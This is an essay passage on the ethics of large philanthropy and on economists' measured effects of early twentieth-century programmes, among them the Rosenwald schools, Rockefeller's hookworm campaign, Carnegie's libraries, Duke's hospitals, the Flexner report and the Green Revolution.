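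The discovery argument is a direct reply to the charge that foundations are unaccountable, because it treats their lack of accountability as useful. Reich gives two examples in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*. The National Endowment for the Arts (Reich mistakenly names the National Endowment for the Humanities) came under attack for helping to fund an award to Andres Serrano, who made the photograph *Piss Christ*, and the Senate voted to end nearly all National Science Foundation money for political science. A foundation could have funded both the award and the research without worrying about its next budget. Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, had told Reich that public scrutiny kept his foundation accountable. Reich replied that a foundation protecting its reputation will be less willing to risk failure, which undermines the best reason for having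 foundations.

This defence doesn't justify foundations' power if they mostly fund safe projects that governments would also fund. When asked whether foundations deliver discovery in practice, Reich said he didn't know.

The discovery argument also doesn't require foundations to last forever, since a thirty-year experiment needs a funder for only thirty years. Reich favours closing dates, partly because an old foundation can become too protective of its reputation. A patient donor who wants to invest for a century would object, but she wants to solve a different problem from the one Reich has in mind.

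Pluralism is a weaker defence of very large fortunes. Reich is ambivalent about it, since small donations from millions of people can also support a wide range of causes. In Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who is wary of foundations' power, summarises Reich's argument that foundations can give minority views a protected outlet and attend to needs that majorities neglect. This fits Weisbrod's theory that charities supply what the median voter won't pay for. But a founder with $50 billion adds only one more decision-maker, who may have much the same views as other billionaires.

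Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) questions whether the faults Reich lists are specific to philanthropy. It parodies his argument by applying his language to writing books, calling scholarship like his an "unaccountable, nontransparent, and perpetual exercise of power". The point is fair, since people in a free society, authors included, influence one another all the time without asking voters first. But a pupil can't ignore a donor's plan for her school as easily as a reader can put down a book.

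### Influence and paternalism

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings objects to philanthropy even when it does a lot of good. Her main example is schools. In an interview with Examining Ethics (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022), she distinguishes two harms. Donors gain control over matters on which citizens should have an equal say, and they treat the people they help as less able to run their own lives.

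Saunders-Hastings illustrates the loss of control with the Gates Foundation, which offered to support states applying for federal education grants if they could show their plans matched its reform priorities. Nobody took a bribe, and the officials presumably wanted more money for their schools, but a rich donor's preferences shaped public policy because the donor could pay. She compares this to a campaign contribution with conditions attached.

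Reich worries less about size, and saw no need to cap foundations at $5 billion or $15 billion, as Pablo Eisenberg and Stanley Katz, two other critics in the same exchange, wanted. He notes that American public schools spent over $600 billion a year, while the Gates Foundation gave away about $3 billion in total. But this comparison probably understates a donor's influence. Schools have already committed most of their money to salaries and buildings, so officials may change a policy to win a fairly small sum that they are free to spend. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, at its 2025 value, is also more than eight times the higher cap.

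Saunders-Hastings defines paternalism as trying to influence someone for her own good in a way that implies she is worse at choosing or acting for herself. It doesn't require coercion. A donor is paternalistic if he hands out bags of soap and toilet paper because poor people might waste $10 in cash, but not if he sends vaccines to a country where nobody can buy them, because cash wouldn't get people what they want. Carnegie fits the definition almost exactly, since his trustee was to help the poor by "doing for them better than they would or could do for themselves".

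One reply is that governments do the same things. Americans who receive food benefits can't use them to buy beer or most hot meals, and legislators often listen to some citizens far more than others. Saunders-Hastings accepts that real governments fall short of political equality and doesn't want them to control everything. She proposes allowing tax deductions only for gifts without restrictions, so that the recipients decide how to use the money. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks politicians mostly pander to voters on the big issues, and that policy would improve if foundations had more influence over it.

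The flaws of real governments are a weaker argument for donor choice than Cowen suggests. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, Saunders-Hastings asks whether "government orthodoxy" neglects the views of the rich. If legislators already give wealthy people too much attention, a second route to influence makes the inequality worse. She would rather tax philanthropists and offer the money in blocks of $10 million or $50 million to anyone with a good proposal, with a jury or a lottery picking the winners. Reich answered that the National Science Foundation already does something similar. The comparison is inexact because the foundation's officials rely on expert reviewers, while she wants to get away from official preferences. His other objection, that a legislature can stop funding the contest if it dislikes the winners, is harder to answer.

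The case for government control is also weaker when the money goes abroad. A mother in Malawi has no vote in the United States, so she has no more say over American aid than over an American billionaire's grants. Saunders-Hastings therefore considers how a gift affects politics in the receiving country. If a foreign donor runs the clinics, voters there may stop holding their own government responsible for health care, and voters in a new democracy may never start.

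Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) that citizens of a democracy should settle basic questions of justice together, such as who gets schooling and medical care and on what terms. When donors provide these things at their own discretion, citizens lose some of that shared authority, even if the donors are kind and came by their money fairly.

Lechterman's argument leaves donors largely free to fund opera, astronomy or their own churches. It counts more strongly against paying for a clinic that the legislature ought to have built. The donor can reply that patients need treatment now and that the legislature had the opportunity to act. The argument seems more convincing as a reason to hand the clinic over once the public will pay for it than as a reason not to open it. The Rockefeller Foundation's early health campaigns used demonstrations to try to persuade governments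 to take over the work.

### Whose money it is

Defenders of property rights hold that the money belongs to the founder, who needs no one's permission to give it away. The economist Christopher Coyne, in his exchange with Reich, treats setting up a foundation as a form of consumption. In his view, paying for public goods is a free choice, just like buying an expensive car. Robert Nozick argued more generally in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that someone who acquired her wealth justly may transfer it to anyone who will take it.

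Reich replies to Coyne that nobody gets a tax deduction for a car. If a foundation is just another purchase, Coyne should want to abolish the deduction and charge sales tax on the foundation. This is a good reply to Coyne but an incomplete one to Nozick, who would willingly give up the subsidy. The argument is also weakest for the very largest gifts, because limits on deductions can shrink the subsidy to a small part of the total.

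In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that nobody has a natural right to their pretax income, because the same legal system that enforces contracts and patents also sets the taxes. In their view, a founder owns what a fair set of laws would leave her, so she can't use her ownership to show that a higher tax would be unfair. This argument defeats the claim that all taxation is theft, but it doesn't prove that any particular tax is fair. It also leaves her free to give away whatever remains after tax.

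Chiara Cordelli goes further in a chapter of *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies*, a 2016 collection she edited with Reich and Lucy Bernholz. She argues that much of what rich people give isn't theirs to give. If unjust policies have left them with too much and other people with too little, they owe some of the money as reparation, and debtors can't choose whom to repay. Suppose a founder owes $2 billion to people whose schools were underfunded because she paid too little tax, and she spends $2 billion on malaria nets instead. On Cordelli's view, she still owes the $2 billion, even though the nets saved many lives.

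Carnegie's treatment of his own workers shows why this idea is appealing. Three years after his essay appeared, his company cut pay at its Homestead steelworks and broke the union there, and in 1898 he gave the area a library. A steelworker could reasonably have felt that Carnegie was giving him back part of his own wages in a form he hadn't asked for.

Cordelli's argument has two difficulties. First, a founder who paid all the tax she legally owed will deny that she owes anything more, and Cordelli cannot answer her without an account of what fair laws would have required. Second, somebody has to work out how much each rich person owes and to whom. If the founder decides this herself, she regains much of the discretion that Cordelli wanted to take away. If the government decides, the people with too little must rely on the same institutions that failed them.

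### A perfect donor, or an earlier tax

Two hypothetical cases help separate these objections. In the first, the donor and her successors always choose the uses that do the most good. In the second, the government first takes a fair share of the windfall and gives no tax relief on what she then donates.

| Objection | If the donor always chose well | If the government taxed the money first |
|---|---|---|
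| Donors waste money | Falls away | Remains, for a smaller sum |
| Taxpayers subsidise private choices | Remains | Falls away |
| Nobody can remove the donor | Weaker, but remains | Remains |
| Foundations can last forever | Mostly falls away | Remains |
| Donors have unequal influence | Remains | Remains, but smaller |
| Donors are paternalistic | Remains | Remains |
| The money is a debt | Remains, unless the right people get it | Falls away if the tax covers the debt |

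If donors were perfect, accountability would matter less, because it is partly a way of catching mistakes. Perpetual foundations would also worry people less, since the main concern is that a dead donor's wishes go out of date, and perfect successors would keep adapting the foundation's plans. But people could still object, as in Newark, to a good plan that a donor made without them, and taxpayers could object to paying for excellent projects they had no part in choosing.

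Taxing the money first would still leave the largest donors with considerable power. A founder with $50 billion who pays 40% of it in tax still has $30 billion, enough to tempt every state government with conditional grants. Reich likewise writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that big philanthropy is an exercise of power "whether tax subsidized or not". Someone who mainly objects to that power would need to support a much higher tax, or rules about what donors may ask for in return.

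Neither change establishes how much good a donor must do to make up for the loss of an equal say. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Doing Good and Doing Well*, Saunders-Hastings calls control by the very rich "presumptively objectionable". That wording leaves open the possibility that a large enough benefit could outweigh the objection. A parent whose child might otherwise die of malaria would probably ask for less in return for losing an equal say than would a voter who dislikes a billionaire's plans for the local school.

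## Measured effects of four industrialists' programmes

The size of philanthropy's benefits matters to anyone who thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh the loss of an equal say. Programmes from the early twentieth century are good to study because most of the people they served have lived out their lives, and researchers can now search entire censuses by computer. Economists have studied four closely. Julius Rosenwald, head of the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck, helped pay for schools, Rockefeller for a campaign against hookworm, Carnegie for libraries, and the tobacco and electricity magnate James B. Duke for hospitals.

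### Schools that county boards would not build

White-run county boards controlled school money in the segregated South, and most Black residents could not vote them out. *The Impact of Rosenwald Schools on Black Achievement* (Aaronson and Mazumder, 2011) reports that Black southerners born between 1880 and 1910 completed three fewer years of school than white southerners, and that the gap did not narrow over those thirty years. In 1911 Alabama's school superintendent noted that local boards disliked building or repairing Black schools even when they had money left after finishing all the work on white ones.

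Booker T. Washington, principal of the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, was frustrated with the boards and looked for northern donors instead. He wrote to Rosenwald in 1912 that many of the places where Black children had lessons were "as bad as stables". Six new schools opened near Tuskegee in about 1913, and Rosenwald agreed to help with up to 100 more. By the time the programme closed in 1932, it had helped build almost 5,000 schools, most with one or two classrooms. They had room for about 36% of the South's rural Black children.

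Rosenwald would contribute only if local people and local government put in at least as much. On average, his fund paid about 20% of the cost of a building, Black residents gave 24%, white residents gave 5%, and public authorities paid 51%. Across the whole programme, the fund paid $4.7 million of the $28.4 million total, or 17%. Its share fell from around 25% for the earliest schools to between 10% and 15% in the last five years. These figures leave out the land, materials and labour that local people donated. Black families also paid taxes, so many of them in effect paid twice for schooling that white families got for their taxes alone.

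Each school had to join the public system, which then paid its teachers. The fund concentrated on things that a hostile school board would struggle to divert to white children, such as buildings, desks and blackboards. Some Black communities asked the fund to drop its requirement for factory-made desks, which they couldn't easily afford. The fund refused, and withheld its final payment until a school met its standards.

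### What the pupils gained

Aaronson and Mazumder estimated what share of a county's rural Black children the Rosenwald schools could hold each year, and measured a child's exposure as the average of this share over the years when the child was aged 7 to 13. Because schools opened at different times, two children from the same county could have very different exposure. They compared rural Black children with rural white and urban Black children, whom the programme did not target. If cotton prices rose and farm families grew richer, for example, rural white children would benefit too, and the comparison would remove that effect.

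Aaronson and Mazumder used the army records of nearly a million men who enlisted in the Second World War. They found that full exposure to the Rosenwald schools, meaning that the schools had a place for every rural Black child in the county, added about 1.2 years of schooling. Full exposure was rare. Average exposure rose from 1% for men born just before 1910 to 36% for those born in 1925, so the schools added a little under half a year to average schooling. Over the same period, the schooling gap between Black and white southern men shrank from about 3 years to 1.8, so the schools account for almost 40% of the narrowing.

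For a few weeks in 1943 the army also recorded scores on a test of general ability. Full exposure to the schools raised Black recruits' scores by 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations, compared with a gap of about 1.1 between Black and white recruits. The gain disappears among men with the same amount of schooling, which suggests it came from the extra time in school. The schools also seem to have helped people leave the South. Among Black southerners aged 17 to 21 in 1940, typical exposure raised the share who had moved north in the previous five years from 1.4% to 2.3%.

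Aaronson and Mazumder estimate that 560,000 of the roughly 650,000 children in Rosenwald schools in the early 1930s would otherwise have attended a different school. About a third of the gain in schooling came from children who would not otherwise have gone to school, and the rest from children who stayed longer, probably because the new schools were better. There are no good records of teaching or buildings to test that explanation.

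Counties that got the earliest schools had slightly lower Black attendance in 1910 than counties that never got one, and it had been rising more slowly. This is evidence against the concern that communities able to raise money for a school already cared more about education. The study also compared counties in Alabama, which got many of the first schools largely because Washington happened to work there, with counties just across the state line. It estimated that a school raised Black attendance relative to white attendance by 5.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2, so the result could be chance. For children aged 9 to 17, who had more time to benefit, the estimate was 7.6 points and less likely to be chance. As a further check, the study tested for an effect on adult height, which schooling should not change, and found none.

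Aaronson and Mazumder estimate that the schools earned a real return of 7% to 9% a year, after counting teachers' pay and the wages pupils gave up by staying in school. Treasury bonds returned about 5% at the time. They assume that each extra year of schooling raised earnings by 5% or 7%.

### Better schooling, the same jobs

Later research tested whether the schools improved employment in adulthood. It followed about 24,000 Black men and 25,000 Black women who had lived in the rural South as children, using Social Security records to link the 1920 and 1940 censuses. Among those born between 1910 and 1914, full exposure added 0.92 years of schooling for men and 0.83 for women. It also made women 8 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force, and women in the labour force had occupations that typically paid 13% more. Men's occupations did not clearly improve overall, although men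 who moved to cities made some gains. People born between 1915 and 1919 gained much less schooling and showed no clear improvement in employment, perhaps because other Black schools had improved by then or because this group was still too young in 1940.

The women's gains in better jobs were mostly in teaching and the men's white-collar gains were largely in shopkeeping, both already common occupations for Black southerners. Neither group made progress in clerical, sales or skilled craft work, even though more of them had finished high school. Nearly half of the firms in a 1940 survey by the federal Women's Bureau had a written or unwritten policy against hiring Black clerical workers. A legislature could have banned these policies, which a fund that built schools could do little to change.

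These results are based on the typical pay for each occupation, so they would miss a raise within the same job, and they end when the oldest people were 29. The main estimates also rely largely on comparisons between counties. When the researchers compared people from the same county, the gain in schooling shrank and was no longer statistically significant, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the larger one. Aaronson and Mazumder, using a much larger sample, did find gains within counties. There is therefore strong evidence that the schools increased education but only weak evidence that they increased men's earnings.

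### Rockefeller's campaign against hookworm

Hookworms enter the body through bare feet, settle in the gut and feed on blood, leaving people exhausted. Perhaps 40% of southerners had hookworm disease in the decades before 1910, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Rockefeller's adviser Frederick Gates wanted him to fund lasting systems instead of short-lived relief, and hookworm seemed a good place to start because medicine worked within a day, and shoes and decent privies prevented reinfection. *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South* adds that, although other southern diseases killed far more people, attacking this notorious worm could quickly win the donors sympathetic attention across the country.

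In 1909 Rockefeller gave $1 million to set up a commission to fight hookworm. When it started work the next year, only four of twelve southern states had a health board with any legal power or a budget. The commission ran travelling clinics where people could look at worm eggs through a microscope, but it spent most of its budget helping counties hire full-time health officers, whose salaries it often paid. The commission had "eradication" in its name, but its leaders knew the worm would return wherever sanitation lapsed. They hoped that reducing infection would persuade governments to build proper health services. Bleakley and Wasserman give local health boards part of the credit for the campaign's success, because the boards watched for the worm's return and continued to teach people about it.

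By 1939 more than 1,370 American counties had a full-time health director, compared with a handful thirty years earlier, and the Rockefeller Foundation had spent over $2.7 million on rural health. Federal money for rural health units had begun to arrive in 1934. This growth fits the foundation's plan, but it doesn't show how many counties would have hired a director without the foundation's money. The campaign's figures are also poor evidence, because it often counted people as cured once they had received the medicine and rarely checked whether they had taken it.

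In *Disease and Development* (2007), the economist Hoyt Bleakley looked for effects of the campaign on schooling and income. If worms had been holding children back, the places with the most infection should have gained the most. He compared groups of neighbouring counties in eleven southern states, using infection rates the commission had measured at the start. He found that school attendance and literacy rose faster where infection had been higher.

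He also compared adult incomes by state and year of birth, treating childhood as lasting 19 years and the campaign as starting in 1910. Someone born in 1891 was too old to benefit, someone born in 1892 had one year of benefit, and anyone born from 1910 onwards had all 19. People from states with more hookworm earned relatively more if they were born late enough to benefit. In a state where infection was 10 percentage points higher, spending all of childhood after the campaign began was associated with about 5.6% higher earnings in 1939.

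### Where the two hookworm analyses part

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had relied partly on Bleakley's study when it recommended programmes that treat children for worms. It asked David Roodman, one of its advisers, to check the results. Bleakley's data and code were effectively lost, so Roodman and three assistants rebuilt almost 50 variables from century-old books and reports. Roodman first repeated the original calculations in *Replication and Reanalysis of Bleakley (2007)* (2017). The table shows how much more each measure rose between 1910 and 1920 where infection had been 10 percentage points higher.

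| | Bleakley | Roodman's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| School enrolment | 0.88 points | 0.93 points |
| Full-time attendance | 1.59 points | 1.61 points |
| Literacy | 0.59 points | 0.61 points |

The two analyses give almost the same results for that decade. Their earnings estimates differ more, at 5.6% in one and about 3% in the reconstruction, but have the same sign. The analyses differ mainly on whether the 1910s were unusual.

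In Bleakley's graph, the gap in school enrolment between places with many hookworm infections and places with few stays about the same from 1870 to 1910, then closes suddenly. Roodman's version of the graph, made with samples of roughly the same size, shows the gap already closing between 1880 and 1900. He tested whether it began to close faster in 1910. If the pace had not changed, there would be a 37% chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one he found.

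By then, complete records from several censuses had become available, which increased the number of people in Roodman's schooling data from about 536,000 to 58 million. In the larger dataset, the gap starts to close around 1880, some thirty years before the first travelling clinic. A difference-in-differences estimate that starts in 1910 therefore counts a change already under way as an effect of the campaign, the same error as in the invented example of the county clinics.

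Roodman found the same problem with income. If the campaign raised incomes, people from states with many worms should have caught up faster in the cohorts born between 1891 and 1910, and then stopped gaining. Instead they caught up at a fairly steady pace across three generations. Bleakley had tested whether a step that rises between those years fits the data, but such a step will fit almost anything that rises over the same period. To show this, Roodman made up a smoothly rising series with no event in it. Two models like Bleakley's, applied to this series, both produced a highly significant "effect".

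The 2017 analysis also found that the schooling gains mostly vanished after adjusting for many other differences between places. After Bleakley sent comments, Roodman (2018), in *Comment*, corrected a bug and several of the variables used in that adjustment. The new results matched nearly all of Bleakley's tables, so the remaining argument against his findings was mainly about timing. In the published version, *The Impacts of Hookworm Eradication in the American South* (2018), Roodman concludes that the campaign "did not leave a telltale imprint" on the records.

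Roodman has the better argument about what caused the change. He had planned only some of his tests in advance, but the step that most weakened the other analysis was simply using more of the census. His result doesn't prove that treatment did nothing, since a long upward trend could hide a small benefit. Neither analysis measures whether the commission's money gave the South functioning health departments sooner, which was what the commission cared about most.

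### Carnegie's libraries and the upkeep rule

Carnegie said he owed his faith in libraries to a Colonel Anderson, who had lent books to him and other working boys in Allegheny, Pennsylvania. Between the 1880s and about 1920, Carnegie and his foundation paid for more than 1,600 public library buildings in the United States. Many towns already had a library, but it was often either a few shelves in a rented room or a private library that charged its members.

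To get a library building from Carnegie, a town had to provide the land and promise to spend a tenth of the grant on the library every year, normally out of taxes. He wanted proof that people valued a library enough to tax themselves for it. Grants were often around $2 per resident, so a town of 5,000 people might receive $10,000 and promise $1,000 a year for books, staff and heating. The town would have spent as much as Carnegie after ten years and three times as much after thirty.

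Some towns applied for a Carnegie library grant and received preliminary approval, but then rejected the money. Voters or councils objected to the tax, residents couldn't agree on a site, or unions opposed taking money from Carnegie because he had broken the Homestead strike. *Knowledge Access* (Enrico Berkes and Peter Nencka, 2021) compares patenting in these towns with patenting in towns that built a library. This is a fairer comparison than one with towns that never applied, since somebody in each town had wanted a library. Over the next twenty years, patenting rose by around a tenth in the towns that built one, relative to the towns that refused.

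A library could well have increased patenting, because it gave people access to technical books they couldn't afford. But a town that refused to pay a small tax may also have been poorer or more divided, and so less likely to produce inventions anyway. The effect is also modest. In a town with five patents a year, a tenth more means one extra patent every two years. If some inventors moved in from neighbouring towns, the gain to the country was even smaller.

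Ezra Karger (2021), in *The Long-Run Effect of Public Libraries on Children*, linked Carnegie's library grants to census records and followed children into adulthood. A grant added 0.10 years of schooling, or about three and a half weeks of a modern school year. It had no effect on wages but raised other income by 4%. Children from towns with grants were less likely to become labourers, factory workers or miners, and more likely to own a farm or do clerical or technical work.

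Once a library was built, Carnegie's foundation had little power over a town that broke its promise. In 1915 the foundation sent the economist Alvin Johnson to inspect libraries, and he found many with untrained staff and poor service. It stopped making new grants for buildings in 1917.

### Duke's hospitals

James B. Duke created the Duke Endowment in 1924 with $40 million, and it received more after his death the following year. He directed about a third of its income to hospitals in North and South Carolina. He believed hospitals had become essential to treating the sick and prolonging life, and he especially wanted them to serve people who couldn't pay. Many hospitals there at the time were small businesses owned by doctors, and many rural counties had none. State and local governments paid for some care but had no programme on this scale.

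The endowment helped non-profit hospitals to build, buy equipment and improve their management. It also paid them a dollar for each day they cared for a charity patient. It usually covered only part of the cost of a new building, and the community had to raise the rest.

Hollingsworth, Karbownik, Thomasson and Wray (2024), in *The Gift of a Lifetime*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of support on infant deaths in North Carolina, where counties began to receive it in different years and some received none. In the 2022 working paper version, support reduced infant mortality by 10%. The reduction was 16% for Black infants and 7% for white infants, enough to close about a third of the mortality gap between them. The effect was also larger for Black infants in the published article. Their mortality rate had been much higher to begin with.

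The benefits seem to have lasted. People born where the endowment had supported a hospital were 9% less likely to die between the ages of 56 and 65, according to the working paper. The new hospitals attracted the better-trained doctors that reformed medical schools were by then producing. Places with these hospitals also gained more from sulfa drugs, which arrived in the late 1930s as the first widely effective treatment for bacterial infections.

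The working paper estimates that the programme saved one infant life for every $20,000 spent, in 2017 dollars. That is very cheap for the United States, although the figure depends on whether it includes contributions from communities and taxpayers. The main weakness, which also affects the evidence on the Rosenwald schools, is that communities had to organise themselves to get the money, and a county that could do this may have been about to improve its health care anyway. The evidence on later deaths is also less direct, because many other things affect people's health over sixty years.

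### What another chooser would have done

These studies estimate the effect of a programme, but none shows what a government would have done with the same money. The best evidence on that is what governments were doing at the time.

The case for the donor is clearest with Rosenwald. As late as 1930, the average southern county spent only 39 cents per head on salaries in Black schools for every dollar per head in white ones. If the state governments had taxed Rosenwald and given the money to local school boards, Black children would almost certainly have seen little of it. But those boards were a poor example of democratic choice, since most Black adults could not vote. The federal government might have done better. In the 1880s the Senate three times passed a bill to distribute school funding according to how many people in each state could not read, but the House never passed it.

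Duke may mainly have given the Carolinas hospitals sooner than the government would have. In 1946, about twenty years after he acted, Congress passed the Hill-Burton Act, which offered federal grants for hospital buildings across the country if states and communities paid a share. Many infants were born in those twenty years, but having hospitals sooner is still a smaller benefit than having them at all.

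Four famous programmes are also weak evidence of how well industrialists chose on average. To measure effects, researchers need a programme that was large, reached different places at different times and left good records. An industrialist's failed scheme in one town rarely meets those conditions, so economists are unlikely ever to study it.

All four programmes relied on other people's money, much of it public. Rosenwald and Carnegie made public support a condition of their grants, Duke's endowment usually expected communities to share the cost of building, and Rockefeller's commission paid for health officers, hoping that governments would take over. Economists therefore measured the effects of joint projects. Rosenwald's schools cost six times what his fund contributed, excluding teachers' pay. He deserves credit for the whole benefit only if the other money would otherwise have been spent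 on something useless.

Some of the public money spent on Rosenwald schools might otherwise have gone to older Black schools, in which case the grants redirected public spending as well as increasing it. The grants may also have prompted new public spending on white children, whom they were not meant to help. Celeste Carruthers and Marianne Wanamaker found that spending on white schools rose in counties with Rosenwald schools. Aaronson and Mazumder quote a 1919 letter in which Robert Moton, Booker T. Washington's successor at Tuskegee, told Rosenwald that his schools were encouraging white people to provide better ones for their own children.

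Matching grants partly address the complaint that donors impose their plans on people. Towns could refuse a Carnegie library, and some did. But matching grants give the decision to whoever controls local government, and many southern towns that accepted Carnegie's money opened their libraries only to white readers. They also exclude places too poor to pay their share. Letters in the Rosenwald archive describe communities that tried to raise the money for a school, fell short and got no grant.

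## Foundations that changed medicine, farming and population policy

Rosenwald and Duke mostly added schools and hospitals to systems that already existed. Other foundations tried to change whole fields, and a few trustees had enormous influence over medical training, farming, the study of heredity and population policy. But their plans could reach millions of people only if governments adopted, paid for or enforced them, so foundations deserve only part of the credit or blame.

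### Fewer and better doctors

Around 1900, local doctors owned most American medical schools and split the students' fees. The American Medical Association (AMA) wanted better training for doctors and fewer competitors for its members. In 1906 its education council inspected and graded all 160 schools, but it was reluctant to attack members' businesses in public. It turned to the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, which Carnegie had set up to pay professors' pensions. The foundation's president, Henry Pritchett, hired Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster who had never been inside a medical school.

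Flexner visited every medical school in the United States and Canada and published his report in 1910. He took Johns Hopkins University as his model and named the schools that fell short. One college in Des Moines had signs for laboratories but no laboratories. He wanted students to spend at least two years at college, then two years studying laboratory science and two treating patients under supervision. He also wanted far fewer schools. Pritchett had privately assured the AMA that the two organisations were working closely together, but he wanted to keep the connection quiet until the report came out, and the report looked like an independent inquiry.

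Rockefeller supplied most of the money for rebuilding. His General Education Board hired Flexner and gave $94 million to 25 medical schools between 1913 and 1929, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The General Education Board*. The board often required a school to raise matching funds and accept reforms. Its most disputed condition was that senior professors live on a salary and hand over their patients' fees to the school. Frederick Gates, the board's chairman until 1917, opposed grants to state universities because he didn't trust voters and legislators to control them. The other trustees overruled him because state universities trained so many of the country's doctors.

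*Comprehensive history of 3-year and accelerated US medical school programs* describes how Flexner's course became the national standard. His report sped up a change that had already begun. Forty-four schools closed or merged in the six years to 1909, and 48 in the six years to 1915. State licensing boards did much of the enforcing. They decided who could practise, and a school could not survive long once a board refused to examine its graduates.

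The medical school closures made doctors scarcer but may have saved lives. Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, compared counties by how close they were to schools that closed, how many doctors those schools had produced and when they shut. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per person by 4%, even after some doctors had moved to underserved areas and others had delayed retirement. Yet infant mortality fell by 8% and mortality among everyone else by 4%. The most likely explanation is that badly trained doctors were doing more harm than good. These are averages, though, and a county's death rate could fall while some residents lost the only doctor who would treat them.

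Longer training also cost more. In a passage quoted in National History Day's *The Consequences of Reform*, Carolyn Moehling and colleagues (2020) argue that the expense kept poor and rural students out of medicine, so fewer new doctors went to the countryside. They suggest that this may have started today's shortage of rural doctors.

### The closing of Black medical schools

Seven medical schools for Black students were open when Flexner made his tour. He recommended developing two of them, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville, and thought the other five wasted money on training that didn't deserve a medical degree. He wanted Black doctors to concentrate on hygiene, partly to stop diseases from spreading to white people. All five schools closed, the last in 1923. In a 1906 directory, 29% of southern Black doctors had attended schools that soon closed, while 57% had attended Howard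 or Meharry, according to The Conversation's *Only 1.6% of US doctors were Black in 1906*.

Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates of Closed Historically Black Medical Schools*, estimated how many doctors the five schools would have trained by 2019 if they had stayed open. The study started from each school's average number of graduates and assumed it would grow every year until it reached 100. One version used the growth rate of Howard and Meharry since 1930, and the other used the faster growth of Morehouse, a much newer school. Because only two of the five schools were still open in 1912, the study also made estimates for those two alone. The first row below is a simpler calculation from the same averages, with no growth.

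| Assumed growth at each school | Graduates lost, all five schools | Graduates lost, two schools |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 3,100 | about 1,800 |
| 0.9 more graduates each year | 27,773 | 10,587 |
| 1.3 more graduates each year | 35,315 | 13,403 |

About nine tenths of the larger estimates for the five schools therefore come from assumed growth. Howard and Meharry achieved such growth, but they had better facilities and outside support. The five were poor, and Campbell and colleagues note that enrolment at Black medical schools had been falling since 1906, when a new rule began to require a high school diploma. Some of the five would probably have closed anyway. The figure of 35,315 often cited in discussions of the report is better read as what the schools could have achieved with generous funding.

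Donors could have provided that funding. Flexner argued that the small sums going to Black medical schools would do more good at two schools than at seven. That was reasonable if the total was fixed, but the General Education Board gave medical schools $94 million in all, so its trustees had some choice about how much went to Black schools. Because of segregation, white medical schools, some of them run by state governments, admitted hardly any Black students who might have gone to the closed schools, and the closures led to a lasting shortage of Black doctors. The country had one Black doctor for every 2,883 Black people in 1910 and one for every 3,377 in 1942.

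By 1913 Pritchett was complaining that the AMA's council was raising standards faster than southern schools could meet them. In 1918 he protested that the council did not show Black medical schools the leniency it showed white ones in the South, and threatened to organise other foundations against the council. By then three of the five schools had closed, and a fourth closed that year.

### From Mexico to the international research centres

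From 1906 to 1914, the General Education Board also paid for agents who worked with the US Department of Agriculture to set up more than 100,000 demonstration farms across the South, where farmers could see the results of new seeds and methods. Senator William Kenyon accused Rockefeller of using his wealth to influence politics. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Congress created a similar service with federal money in 1914 and barred the board from taking part.

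In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation began a research programme with the Mexican government, partly at the suggestion of the US vice-president, Henry Wallace. One of its scientists, Norman Borlaug, bred wheat that resisted a fungus called rust. He then crossed it with dwarf varieties, which put more of their energy into grain and have short, stiff stems that can hold up a heavy head. Tall wheat tends to fall over when farmers use a lot of fertiliser.

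The Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960, and a sister institute for wheat and maize followed in Mexico. National aid agencies soon helped pay for them. The institutes gave seed to any country that wanted it, and farmers could save seed from their wheat or rice harvest to plant or sell to neighbours. By the late 1970s the new high-yielding wheat covered about two thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan. The spread of high-yielding crops became known as the Green Revolution.

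Governments had done little of this research themselves. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, report that around 1960 India's national rice programme made at most a few dozen crosses between varieties each year, while the new rice institute averaged over 2,500 in its early years. Colonial governments had mostly studied export crops such as sugar. Reich's discovery argument fits this case well, but the motives were mixed, as American officials and donors also feared that hungry peasants in Asia and Latin America would turn to communism.

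The seeds needed a great deal of public help to succeed. India's government imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, promised farmers a minimum price and subsidised fertiliser. Governments and development agencies now supply most of the international centres' combined budget of nearly $1 billion a year.

### What the new crops did for incomes and infants

Gollin and colleagues estimated the effects in two steps, first using difference-in-differences to compare crops within the same country, with data from 90 developing countries. High-yielding rice and wheat were available by 1965, for example, but breeders released improved lentils only in the 1980s, so lentils could serve as a comparison for rice until then. Yields of the different crops had not been diverging before the releases.

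In the second step, they used what each country grew before the Green Revolution to work out how much the new varieties would raise its total yield. Take an invented country where wheat makes up half of production, sorghum 30% and other crops 20%. If new varieties raise wheat yields by 60% and sorghum yields by 10%, and do nothing for the rest, the index is

0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.33

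so total yield rises by 33%. They could then compare incomes in countries that stood to gain a lot with incomes in countries that stood to gain little.

The new varieties raised food crop yields across the developing world by 44% between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have left income per person 17% lower in 2010, a loss of $1,273 a year, or $392 in today's least developed countries. The cumulative loss would have been $83 trillion. The population would also have been 223 million larger, because higher yields led families to have fewer children.

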